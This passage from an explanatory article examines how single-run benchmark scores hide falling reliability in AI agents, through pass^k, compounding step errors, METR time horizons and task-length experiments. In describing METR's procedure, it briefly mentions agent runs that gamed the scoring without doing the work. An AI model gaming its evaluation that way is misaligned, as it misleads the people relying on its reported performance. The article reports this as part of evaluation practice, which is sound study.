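# How single-snapshot accuracy hides declining reliability in LLM agents, and the tests that vary scale and time

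## What a fixed-snapshot score measures and what it can hide

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop of steps. At each step the model writes text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as one that searches a database, edits a file or sends a message. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues from there until the attempt ends. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and operate computers. Developers test an agent on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking each one, and publish the share of tasks it solved. That share is useful, but it describes the agent at only one setting, and people later use agents for longer jobs, with months of stored conversations, and after the software around the model has changed.

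### From an agent to a number

The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop, passes along tool requests and supplies the model's instructions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting. In practice nobody can score the model or the harness without the other, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the agent under test as both together. A score therefore applies only to the versions of the model and harness that were tested. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in. Engineers changed the harness to reset the context. When they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the problem was gone and the resets were no longer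 needed.

A session is one complete conversation or period of work, after which the harness clears the context. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". A memory system is the part of the harness that stores information from past sessions and returns some of it when a later task needs it. The agent's answers then depend on what is stored as well as on the model.

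For a concrete case of marking, take the customer-service benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built. In one of its retail tasks a second language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, and who will take whichever option saves more money if only one is possible. The agent talks to the customer, looks up the orders and changes the shop's database. Afterwards a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contained two required sums of money. If both checks pass, the run scores 1, otherwise 0. The retail part has 115 tasks, and the average of the ones and zeros is the accuracy. (The marking is a little generous: an agent that processed the return without asking the customer to confirm would break the shop's policy and still score 1.)

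Benchmarks typically report one such number from one run in a fixed environment, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, call the equivalent figure for memory systems fixed-snapshot accuracy, and the term suits agents generally. Behind it the tester has fixed:

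- the length of the tasks, at whatever the benchmark's writers chose
- the contents of memory, which are usually empty and otherwise one prepared history
- the number of attempts, often one per task
- the version of the agent, meaning the model and harness as they stood on the day
- the time in use, which is nil, because every run starts from a fresh state

### One attempt and every attempt

The number of attempts is the easiest of these to vary. Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it an hour later. Pass@1 is the probability of success on one attempt, averaged over the tasks. Yao and colleagues added pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed, also averaged over the tasks. An older measure from code generation, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises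 with k while pass^k falls.

To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. This equals C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Six successes in eight runs give 15 fully successful pairs out of 28, so pass^2 is 54%.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of passing each attempt, which passes three times in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. That calculation is right for a single task, but on a benchmark with an average of 75%, pass^3 could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. It is 42% if the agent has a 75% chance on every task, and 75% if it always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest. Pass@1 is 75% in both cases. Real benchmarks do differ in this way. *New Report: Expanding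 the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two sets of questions, one about small tables and the other about the validity of logical arguments. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each set. Their results on any given table question were steadier than on any given logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another.

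In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If it had had an independent 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight. So the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and many others only sometimes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this division explicit, sorting tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs, or never.

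The rankings can change too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 tasks in simulated business software. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 (58.31%) but second on pass^20 (46.89%). Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of only 17.60%. These pass^20 figures are somewhat high because they are plug-in estimates, which raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. For example, GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 runs in 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%), but its listed pass^20 is 11.75%.

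Engineers outside AI routinely attach conditions to the word reliability. The international standard that NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adopts defines it as performing as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Here reliability means the probability that an agent succeeds under stated conditions, such as task length, memory size, the number of calls it may make to its memory, and time in use. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include how well an agent copes with reworded instructions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do.) A fixed-snapshot score estimates the probability of success under one set of conditions. Pass^k gives less credit for lucky successes, but all k runs still start from the same memory and involve tasks of the same length.

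### The simplest model of decline

Suppose a task takes H steps, each depending on the ones before, and the agent carries out each step correctly with probability r, its per-step reliability. It gets the first step right with probability r, the first two with probability r × r, and so on, which gives

success = r^H.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, states the rule in this notation, and Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same rule with other letters. Small differences in r grow quickly:

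| Steps (H) | r = 0.99 | r = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

On a benchmark of five-step tasks, the two agents are nine points apart and both score fairly well. At 100 steps, one succeeds more than seven times as often as the other, but neither is reliable enough to run unattended. Sinha and colleagues also use the rule to calculate the task length at which success falls to a chosen level s: H = ln(s) / ln(r). For s = 50%, H is about 69 steps at r = 0.99 and 23 at r = 0.97, so cutting the error rate by two-thirds roughly triples the task length the agent can manage. To finish 100-step tasks 90% of the time, an agent needs r of about 99.9%.

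In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a continuous-time version of the rule: an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where task length is the time a human would need. Its success rate would then halve each time the task length grew by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay.

All this assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Any of these assumptions could be false, and false assumptions would not all skew the result in the same direction.

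The formula assumes that errors are independent. If they bunch together instead, it underestimates how often an agent completes long tasks. For example, an agent that gets every step wrong in 1% of its runs and every step right in the other 99% has an average step accuracy of 99%, but it completes 100-step tasks 99% of the time, where the formula predicts 37%. The formula overestimates completion if steps get harder to execute as the task goes on, and there is evidence that they do. Sinha and colleagues gave models a complete plan and a lookup table and asked them only to keep a running sum. Accuracy fell on later turns, and fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in earlier turns, although models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this second effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports steeper declines than the formula predicts for most of the models tested, and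 attributes them to errors that persist from step to step. Since bunching alone would make the decline shallower, a failure rate that rises with task length seems the better explanation.

In Mittal's data, the model Qwen2.5-72B had to follow a hidden chain by making tool calls. It succeeded every time at 2 and 4 steps, 87% of the time at 8 and 13% at 16, so it would have scored 100% on a benchmark that stopped at 4 steps. Under r^H, doubling the steps squares the success rate, so the rate at 16 steps should have been about 76%. The rates look like multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about fifteen runs at each length, but the gap between 76% and 13% is unlikely to be noise alone.

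The assumption of equal difficulty is doubtful both within and between kinds of work. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), agents that act in physical or simulated spaces can break down after a handful of actions, while web agents can handle the same number of steps. A buyer can therefore infer little about one domain from the per-step success rate, r, in another. Differences between tasks can also look like a change in reliability over time. If half of all tasks have r = 0.99 throughout and the other half have r = 0.90, average success is 77% at 5 steps and 31% at 50. Fitting a single r to each average gives 0.949 for the short tasks and 0.977 for the long ones. Although r is constant within each task, the fitted value rises because the agent fails most of the hard tasks when they are long. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that agents grow more reliable as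 they go.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis after Gus Hamilton's analysis found a falling failure rate for every model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help separate the two explanations, but only under further assumptions.

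An agent that runs its own tests and repairs what it broke will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and how often agents manage this depends on the task and the harness. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law, which seems about right. It explains why an agent can score well on short tasks and still do poorly on long ones, but it doesn't reliably predict how poorly.

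### The mix of tasks

A benchmark's average score can hide poor results on long tasks even when the benchmark includes them. Suppose a benchmark has 90 short tasks, which an agent solves 95% of the time, and 10 long ones, which it solves 40% of the time. (An agent with a per-step success rate of r = 0.99 would score about that on tasks of 5 and 90 steps.) The expected score is (90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.40) / 100, or 89.5%. For a user whose tasks are half long and half short, the expected success rate is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 67.5%.

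Suppose the developer then releases a new version that solves 98% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones. The benchmark score rises to 90.2%, but success on long tasks has halved, and the success rate for the user with the even mix has fallen to 59%.

Rerunning the benchmark would not expose this, because every run uses the same weights. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions and carries more uncertainty. But if the benchmark under-represents long tasks, so does the population of questions similar to it. NIST separately advises that test sets should represent the conditions of expected use. To estimate accuracy under those conditions, a user needs the success rate for each task length, weighted by the share of tasks of that length in their own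 work.

### Length, stored history and time in use

Three quantities can change while a published score stays the same, and later tests vary each of them. The first is task length, the number of dependent steps a task requires. The second is the size of the stored history, the amount of past material in the memory system when a task begins. The third is time in use, how long the agent has been working, counted in sessions or months.

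Task length, stored history and time in deployment can vary independently. An agent can face a 100-step task on its first day with an empty memory. It can also face a one-line question that takes few steps but is hard because the answer has to be found among hundreds of stored conversations. An agent that has spent a year on short requests, with its memory wiped every night, has no more stored history than it had at the start. It may still have got worse because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, companies migrate databases, change data formats and update tools around a working agent. Chen and colleagues make a related distinction, treating the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can attend to and the persistence of information across sessions as logically independent.

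Reliability can decline with task length, accumulated history or time in use, and a decline with one does not imply a decline with another. Mittal kept the number of steps constant and shortened the text the models carried forward. This should have helped if accumulated text were the problem, but success fell faster with task length. The effect of history also depends on the memory system. When Shao and colleagues added irrelevant sessions and kept the evidence fixed, one system became less reliable while another, paired with larger models, stayed level. Time in use is the hardest to isolate because a deployed agent usually accumulates history and its owners usually change the software. A drop after six months could come from a fuller memory, a changed tool or a new model version, and success rates alone are not enough to identify the cause.

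## 2024 to early 2026: repeated runs and time horizons

Between 2024 and early 2026, researchers developed two ways to learn more about an agent than its average score shows. They ran each task several times, and they sorted tasks by length to see how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Neither method varies the agent's memory or how long it has been in use.

### From τ-bench to ShellBench

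In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench tasks on one attempt but about 25% on all eight. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) allows a similar comparison for current models. It contains 100 everyday tasks modelled on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Each task comes with a workspace of emails, receipts, calendars and other files (a median of 188), some of which are outdated or contradict one another. The team ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task, for a total of 53,100 runs. They recorded whether at least one of the three attempts succeeded (pass@3) and whether all three did (pass^3).

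GPT-6 Astra had the highest average. It passed 62.5% of single attempts, and it solved 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% in all three.

If Astra had the same 62.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would pass three times in a row with probability 0.625³, or 24%, and at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.375³, or 95%. The observed rate is twice as high for three passes in a row and 20 points lower for at least one pass because, as with GPT-4o, the tasks differ in difficulty. Requiring repeated successes lowers the agent's pass rate only a little on easy tasks, and allowing extra attempts raises it only a little on hard ones. Differences between the five harnesses pooled in the published figures are too small to explain the gaps. Astra's score ranged from 55.4% in one harness to 65.3% in another, and cubing its score in each harness and averaging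 the results still predicts only a 25% chance of three passes in a row.

The three percentages also determine how often Astra passed all, some, or none of the attempts in a group of three. It passed all three in 49% of groups, two in about 15%, one in about 11%, and none in 25%. So in roughly a quarter of groups, whether the user got a correct result depended on which attempt they got.

Comparing this with τ-bench requires extrapolating to eight attempts. If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve that fits all three published figures well), Astra would pass all eight about 39% of the time. That is well above GPT-4o's result, though their single-attempt scores are nearly the same. The difference doesn't show progress in consistency, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks.

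The benchmark score hardly changes from run to run because the tasks an agent newly fails are roughly balanced by those it newly passes. Koc and colleagues compared the three attempts as if each were a complete run of the benchmark, and the standard deviation between their scores was typically 2 percentage points. A developer who ran the benchmark twice would see almost the same score and might wrongly conclude that the agent succeeds on the same tasks each time.

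Some of the inconsistency comes from the grading. A second language model grades 90 of the 100 tasks against a list of criteria, and a run passes only if it meets all of them. When the team had the same finished work graded repeatedly, 6 of 40 submissions received both a pass and a fail. Strict criteria also contribute. One task asks for a restaurant that every guest at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. Across all models, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, which would have satisfied a user who only wanted somewhere to eat. But only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because the answer didn't name the files behind the choice. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts failed for that reason alone in one harness, and one of nine did in another.

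### Four dimensions of reliability

Pass^k covers only whether the agent succeeds again under the same conditions. In February 2026 a group at Princeton University released a broader set of measures, which they later revised for ICML, a machine-learning conference. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and car safety, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency: whether repeated runs give the same outcome, by similar actions and at similar cost
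- robustness: whether the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that call for web browsing, file handling and reasoning. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. They then reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the data format, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was.

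Their measure of outcome consistency works as follows. For each task, let p be the share of runs that succeeded. The task scores (2p − 1)², and the benchmark's score is the average over tasks:

C_out = average of (2p − 1)².

Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The scale is symmetrical, so two successes also give 0.04 and no successes give 1. Expanding the square shows how this relates to the older measures: with enough runs, C_out equals 1 − 4 × (pass@1 − pass^2). It therefore falls as the gap between succeeding once and succeeding twice widens. ShellBench's figures for GPT-6 Astra imply a pass^2 of about 54% and hence a C_out of about 0.65. (Five runs per task is on the low side for this formula. An agent with an even chance on every attempt should score 0, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average.)

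The main finding was that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and how much computation they used varied a lot. Most coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

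That finding depends partly on how the group built its overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so those scores could barely rise. More importantly, C_out gives a model a perfect consistency score on a task it fails every time. Suppose an older model fails a task five times out of five and its successor succeeds three times out of five. The task's consistency drops from 1 to 0.04, although the newer model is more useful. This may partly explain why small models do well on C_out. A company deciding whether to let an agent work unattended would learn more from pass^k, which gives no credit for failing every time.

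The distinction between predictable and unpredictable failure is still useful. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of its requests, its owner can identify them and send them to a person, but someone has to check every request if the failing tenth changes daily.

### Whether very high accuracy would settle the matter

An agent that never fails is always consistent, which suggests that reliability might not need separate study if accuracy keeps rising. The formula partly supports this. When average accuracy a is above one half, C_out is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%.

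In *New Paper*, their post introducing the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working on their own where the stakes are high would need accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. They are answering the objection that people could perhaps tolerate a 1% error rate even if the errors were completely unpredictable. The revised paper adds that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so accuracy on the tasks of interest is likely to stay well short of perfect.

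The post gives no calculation for this range, which is a judgement, but arithmetic makes it plausible. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day fails on average ten times a day at 99% accuracy, once a day at 99.9%, and once every hundred days at 99.999%. Whether one failure a day is acceptable depends on its consequences, since a wrong product recommendation is a nuisance but a wrong payment may be hard to recover.

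Current benchmarks could not confirm such rates. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. For 99.999%, the tester needs about 300,000. The Princeton group's basic repeated-run test gave each agent 825 runs on GAIA and 130 on τ-bench. ShellBench's best combination of model and harness passed 65.3% of attempts, far below such rates, but its designers screened tasks for difficulty and its marking is strict, so accuracy on routine requests could be much higher.

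The authors also consider whether slow progress might still be fast enough. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They call this an expectation, and the two years of data cannot test it because most of the models were far from 99%.

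### How METR measures a time horizon

Repeated runs show whether an agent can do the same task again, but not how long a task it can handle. Testing that requires a common measure of length. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, uses the time a skilled person would need. Counting the agent's steps is awkward, since one agent may finish in five steps what another does in fifty.

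Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.
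2. It runs the agent six times on each task and checks for runs that gamed the scoring without doing the work.
3. It fits a curve that gives the agent's probability of success for each human task time.
4. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the 50% and 80% time horizons.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task time, which means it has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

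where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. Success is 80% when (t/h)^β equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). With β = 1 that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with β = 0.6 it is a tenth. Two agents can therefore have the same 50% horizon and very different 80% horizons.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR times come to each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would, so the horizon doesn't mean that an agent could do 12 hours of an experienced employee's work. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

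Kwa and colleagues estimated that o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, by March 2026, METR's estimate was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later.

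The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks, that the human times for those tasks are more often guesses, and that the best agents now solve nearly everything in the set. METR (2026) had already enlarged the set in January and re-estimated 14 models, with most results falling inside the earlier confidence intervals. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. So for the strongest current agents, the 50% horizon is better read as "longer than this test can measure" than as a number of hours.

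METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, but that wouldn't show how long the 99% horizon is today.

### A constant failure rate and the 0.32 ratio

If success fell with length in a simple, known way, one could calculate the 99% horizon from the 50% horizon without measuring it. The constant-rate model from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which Toby Ord has since withdrawn, would have made this possible. It is the r^H rule with human minutes in place of steps, and the task length over which success halves is the 50% horizon, h:

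S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Setting S(t) to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives t/h = ln(1/0.8) / ln 2 = 0.223 / 0.693, or 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent. The same calculation gives ratios of 0.15 for a 90% success rate and 0.0145 for 99%.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's two horizons for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave those for Claude Opus 4.5. Both pairs predate a correction that METR made to its calculations in March 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6 the reported 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

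| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 70 min | 0.10 | 3 h 52 min |

All three ratios are well below 0.32. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, would imply an 80% horizon of 1 hour 42 minutes, though the 70-minute figure is also uncertain. The shape of METR's curve cannot explain the difference either. If the failure rate were constant, a logistic curve fitted to the results would have a β of at least 1, and the ratio would be at least 0.25.

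The table also shows how much the choice of success rate matters. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. Some of that difference may be noise, but a buyer who needed an 80% success rate had much less reason to upgrade than someone would conclude from the 50% horizon alone.

The two models' predictions differ more at higher success rates. With a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, an agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. The logistic curve through Claude Opus 4.6's two reported points puts the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. Neither estimate is very trustworthy, because both extrapolate far beyond the tasks that determine the curves. But they differ by a factor of about 30, so a user can learn almost nothing from the 50% horizon alone about how short tasks must be for an agent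 to be dependable.

### Why a mix of easy and hard tasks flattens the curve

Low ratios do not require the failure rate to change during a task. A mixture of tasks with different constant rates is enough.

A hypothetical agent faces equal numbers of hard, medium and easy tasks, on which its half-lives are 1, 12 and 144 hours respectively. The last column gives the success rate of a second agent with a single half-life of 10.4 hours, chosen so that both agents have the same 50% horizon.

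| Task length | Hard | Middle | Easy | Average | Single half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 h | 47% | 94% | 99% | 80% | 93% |
| 4 h | 6% | 79% | 98% | 61% | 77% |
| 10.4 h | under 1% | 55% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 h | under 1% | 18% | 87% | 35% | 14% |

The hard tasks lower the average success rate to 80% at just over an hour. By four hours the agent fails almost all of them, so they can't lower the average much further. The remaining successes come from the other two kinds of task, where success declines slowly, so the average doesn't fall to 50% until 10.4 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.11, close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, although within each kind of task it is exactly 0.32.

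This changes what an 80% horizon means for a particular user. Someone whose tasks are all of the middle kind could expect 80% success on tasks of up to 3.9 hours, while someone with only hard tasks could expect it on tasks of up to about 20 minutes. The published average of 1.1 hours would be wrong for both. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Moss (2026), in which the 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten depending on whether it is calculated for a typical task or averaged over all tasks.

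There is good evidence that tasks of similar length do differ this much. METR reports that, among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks. All of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The comparable share for GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, from groups of three attempts, is 74%.

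OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows a similar pattern in the company's own work. It estimates that by October its coding agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of task length, doubling the length would have squared the success rate, reducing it to 21%. Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. These are internal estimates, and the two length bands may contain different mixtures of work.

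People's success rates flatten too. Gus Hamilton fitted a family of curves in which a shape of 1 means a constant failure rate and lower values mean a flatter curve. Zhao reports Hamilton's shape values as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also flatten the human curve, so this result alone doesn't show that people become less likely to fail as they go.

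Repeated runs can test whether the failure rate is constant within each task. If it is, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a task as on one run of a task twice as long with the same failure rate. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it should also hold on average if the range of difficulty is the same at every length. The agent's pass^2 on one-hour tasks should then equal its pass@1 on two-hour tasks.

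When Zhao applied this test to METR's original set of tasks, the five leading models succeeded in both runs more often than they would have at a constant failure rate, even when the two runs came from separate batches. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao cites, found something similar with four runs. The 50% horizon for succeeding in all four was shorter than the single-run horizon by a factor of about 2.3, whereas a constant failure rate would make it shorter by a factor of four.

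At face value, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what the flat curve seemed to show. But the result rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data, and on the newer set of tasks it also depends on how METR obtained the human times. Another explanation is that human time may only roughly predict what an agent finds difficult, in which case each task would be closer to always solved or never solved, whatever its length. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

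## March to September 2026: experiments that lengthen the task

METR's results show that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but not why, because its long tasks differ from its short ones in many ways besides length. In 2026 several researchers ran experiments in which they set the length themselves. Three features of longer tasks could explain the failures: they give an agent more chances to make a mistake, fill the model's context with more text, and leave more room for early mistakes to cause later ones. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. For example, cutting old text from the context should help if the amount of text is the problem, but could do harm if the agent still needs some of that text.

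### Four task lengths and three kinds of work

In spring 2026 Aaditya Khanal, Yangyang Tao and Junxiu Zhou released *Beyond pass@1*, which tests ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 396 tasks. The tasks cover software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks of each kind at each of four lengths. Length is the researchers' estimate of how long a person would need. One short software task is to correct an off-by-one error, and a long one is to add login checks to a small web application. Each model attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, a plain one and one that let it keep notes, for a total of 23,392 runs.

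Besides pass@1, the authors report a partial-credit measure that they call the Graceful Degradation Score. They split each task into three to six subtasks, give each a weight so that the weights add up to 1, and add up the weights of the subtasks the agent completed. For a task about a slow database query, finding the cause earns 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. In the plain harness the averages over all ten models were:

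| | Up to 5 min | 5 to 30 min | 30 min to 2 h | Over 2 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores halved in software work but barely changed in document processing. One likely reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

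The software average also hides a split between models. On software tasks of over 30 minutes, five of the models passed about 70% or more and the other five passed 21% or less, so the steep fall in the average mostly reflects the weaker five.

Comparing individual models gives the clearest support for testing at several lengths. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B performed almost equally on the shortest tasks, passing 74.7% and 75.8%. On the longest, Llama passed 54.5% and Qwen 34.3%, a gap that their short-task scores gave no reason to expect.

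Keeping notes did not raise any model's partial credit on tasks longer than 30 minutes, and Kimi K2.5 scored lower with notes (0.71) than without them (0.85). Each note requires a tool call, and the harness repeats all the notes at every step, so the notes may have used up room that the agents needed for the task.

### Whether success falls faster than r^H

The paper defines a Reliability Decay Curve as pass^k plotted against task length, although the published curve shows pass@1. It concludes that for most models the curve falls faster than the r^H rule predicts. The check treats medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long, so a model that passes a share p of short tasks should pass p² of medium tasks and p⁴ of long ones. On long tasks, Qwen3 30B had a predicted pass rate of 33% but passed 22.2%. On medium tasks, Mistral Nemo had a predicted pass rate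 of 28.6% but passed 12.1%.

Those two cases are not typical. The same method, applied to the average over all models, predicts 0.763⁴, or 34%, on long tasks, but the actual figure was 50.5%. Eight of the ten models beat their own predictions on long tasks. On medium tasks, six fell short, one of them by a fraction of a point. The claim of a faster decline therefore depends on which models and task lengths one picks. The data don't establish a constant failure rate either, because each length group contains different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks also keeps the average up on long tasks.

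For a given error rate, errors that tend to occur together make an agent more likely to get every step right, because more runs have no errors at all. Khanal and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, in which they claim the opposite. The idea that a confused agent stays confused doesn't support their claim, because if a single error is enough to fail the task, nothing the agent does afterwards can change the result.

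Some of the long runs may have failed because the harness stopped them. The paper gives the step limit as 50 in one place and 70 in another, and its longest tasks need an estimated 60 steps. The harness also ended any run that used 120,000 input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) or made the same call three times within six steps. If the token count includes the history each time the harness resends it, and the history grows by 500 tokens a step, a run could complete only 21 steps.

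Step limits can greatly affect scores. On the hard tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% after 100 steps and 76.5% after 200. A tester who stopped at 100 would have counted much unfinished work as failure. Readers need to know how many failed runs hit a limit to distinguish unfinished work from other failures.

### Variance and "meltdown"

*Beyond pass@1* introduces two further measures, and both are easy to misread. The first, the Variance Amplification Factor, is the variance in per-task success rates among tasks of over 30 minutes divided by the variance among shorter tasks. The four strongest models had factors between 2.37 and 2.60 and the others had at most 1.26, so the authors describe a high factor as a sign of capability.

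Nearly all of this follows from the models' averages. If every result is a one or a zero and the average is p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Dividing that quantity for longer tasks by the same quantity for shorter ones comes close to the published factors:

| Model | Passed, up to 30 min | Passed, over 30 min | Factor expected from p(1 − p) | Reported factor |
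|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
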